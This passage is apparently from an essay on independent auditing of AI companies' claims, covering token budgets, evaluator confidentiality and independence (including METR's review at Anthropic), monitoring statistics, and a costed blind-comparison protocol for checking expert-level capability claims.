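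Token budgets can have an equally large effect. When the UK institute raised a model's allowance on a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound. It also asks outside testers of its models to include at least one run in Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable for estimating what customers can do, but a tester who followed only the developer's advice would miss whatever the developer had overlooked.

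The guidance from NIST and NAAIMES, the international network of government evaluators, covers how to calculate and word a result. Auditors could immediately adopt its rules on margins of error and on using separate questions for tuning, but the guidance is voluntary, so companies can ignore it.

### Objections

Confidentiality is the most serious practical obstacle, but it doesn't always hinder verification as much as it did in the Anthropic study. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' private reasoning. METR reported no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those it noted. When details have to stay secret, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a summary to the public. A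 regulator who had the full report could then tell whether the summary was fair. The STREAM reporting standard has a similar provision.

Companies also worry about theft. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can see a model's word probabilities may work out details of its design, and that evaluators who work for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. Their remedies include temporary accounts, rooms where assessors can read documents but not copy them, and records of who opened which file. Banks and drug companies already use such methods with their inspectors.

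Deep checks take a lot of skilled labour. METR's team spent about half a person-year of work at Anthropic, and Apollo's pilot would take two person-years if all six members worked full time. OpenAI released four main models between March and September 2026. Assessing each one on Apollo's scale would need most of a small organisation's staff, so evaluators will have to save the deepest checks for large jumps in capability and automate the rest.

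Paying an auditor creates a conflict of interest, so METR took no money from Anthropic, only free use of its models. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise the redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. One member of its team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

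Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. The objection about authority is hard to rebut, since even a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor the way Anthropic could dismiss METR. The objection about independence is weaker in this case, because METR published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the US.

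A correct assessment can also go out of date, because companies keep changing models after a test, as OpenAI did with o3. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to every finding, so that it lapses automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They would combine occasional deep reviews with continuous automatic tests.

Automatic tests are good at catching large changes but poor at small ones. Suppose a monitor asks a model 200 new questions each week, and the model usually gets 80% right. The standard margin of error for the difference between two weeks is about 8 points, so the model could get noticeably worse before anyone could be sure.

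### Who would check a claim of expertise

Almost all these schemes cover safety. Brundage and colleagues complain that no institutions ensure that AI works "safely and as advertised", but they define auditing as the verification of safety and security claims. OpenAI's embedded assessors study alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of them would be responsible for checking a claim by Altman that the next model was a PhD-level expert in some subject.

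The boundary isn't perfectly sharp. Brundage and colleagues count harm from an unreliable model among the risks to audit, so an auditor could reasonably examine a claim that a chatbot is as good as a doctor, but not a claim that it writes marketing copy like a professional.

Advertising regulators are the obvious candidates to check companies' capability claims. In the US, the FTC can demand the evidence behind a factual claim. Companies can also challenge each other's advertising before the National Advertising Division, which the industry runs. In 2025 the Division recommended that Apple change its claim that a set of AI features was "available now", because some of them weren't. But these bodies mostly judge the evidence a company already has, and they don't run their own tests of, for example, whether a model drafts contracts as well as lawyers do.

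Government institutes have the staff to run tests. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the American models did better. This was a useful check on commercial capability, but a US agency had an interest in the result. The center would be more convincing as a general verification service if it tested American companies' launch claims the same way.

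Independent testing companies and professional bodies could also do the work. Suppose a company claims that its model drafts commercial contracts at expert level. A fair check might go like this:

1. The company names the exact model, tools and effort setting, and agrees to publish the result whatever it is.
2. The checker defines "expert", for instance as a lawyer with at least four years' experience in the field, and sets a pass mark.
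3. Lawyers with no tie to the company supply 96 real requests that have never been public.
4. Other lawyers write a contract for each request, with their normal reference materials and a normal amount of time. The model does the same work.
5. Three more lawyers compare each pair without knowing which contract came from the model, and record how serious any mistakes are.

If ties count as half a win, a score of 50% means the model matches the lawyers. With 96 requests, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a score of 62% would be good evidence that graders prefer the model's work. At GDPval's average of seven hours a task, writing the contracts would take 672 hours. Three graders spending an hour on each pair would add 288 hours, for a total of 960, or about half a working year. At $100 an hour, that comes to $96,000.

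The same check in 30 fields would take about 15 working years and cost nearly $3 million, and it would still cover far less than "anything". A leading AI company could easily afford this, although the result would apply only to the model tested. The larger obstacle is that no company has to commission such a test, and one that expects to do badly has good reason not to. OpenAI says outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation" in its safety work. Its claims about its models' expertise carry the same risk, and it could invite similar assessors to check them.
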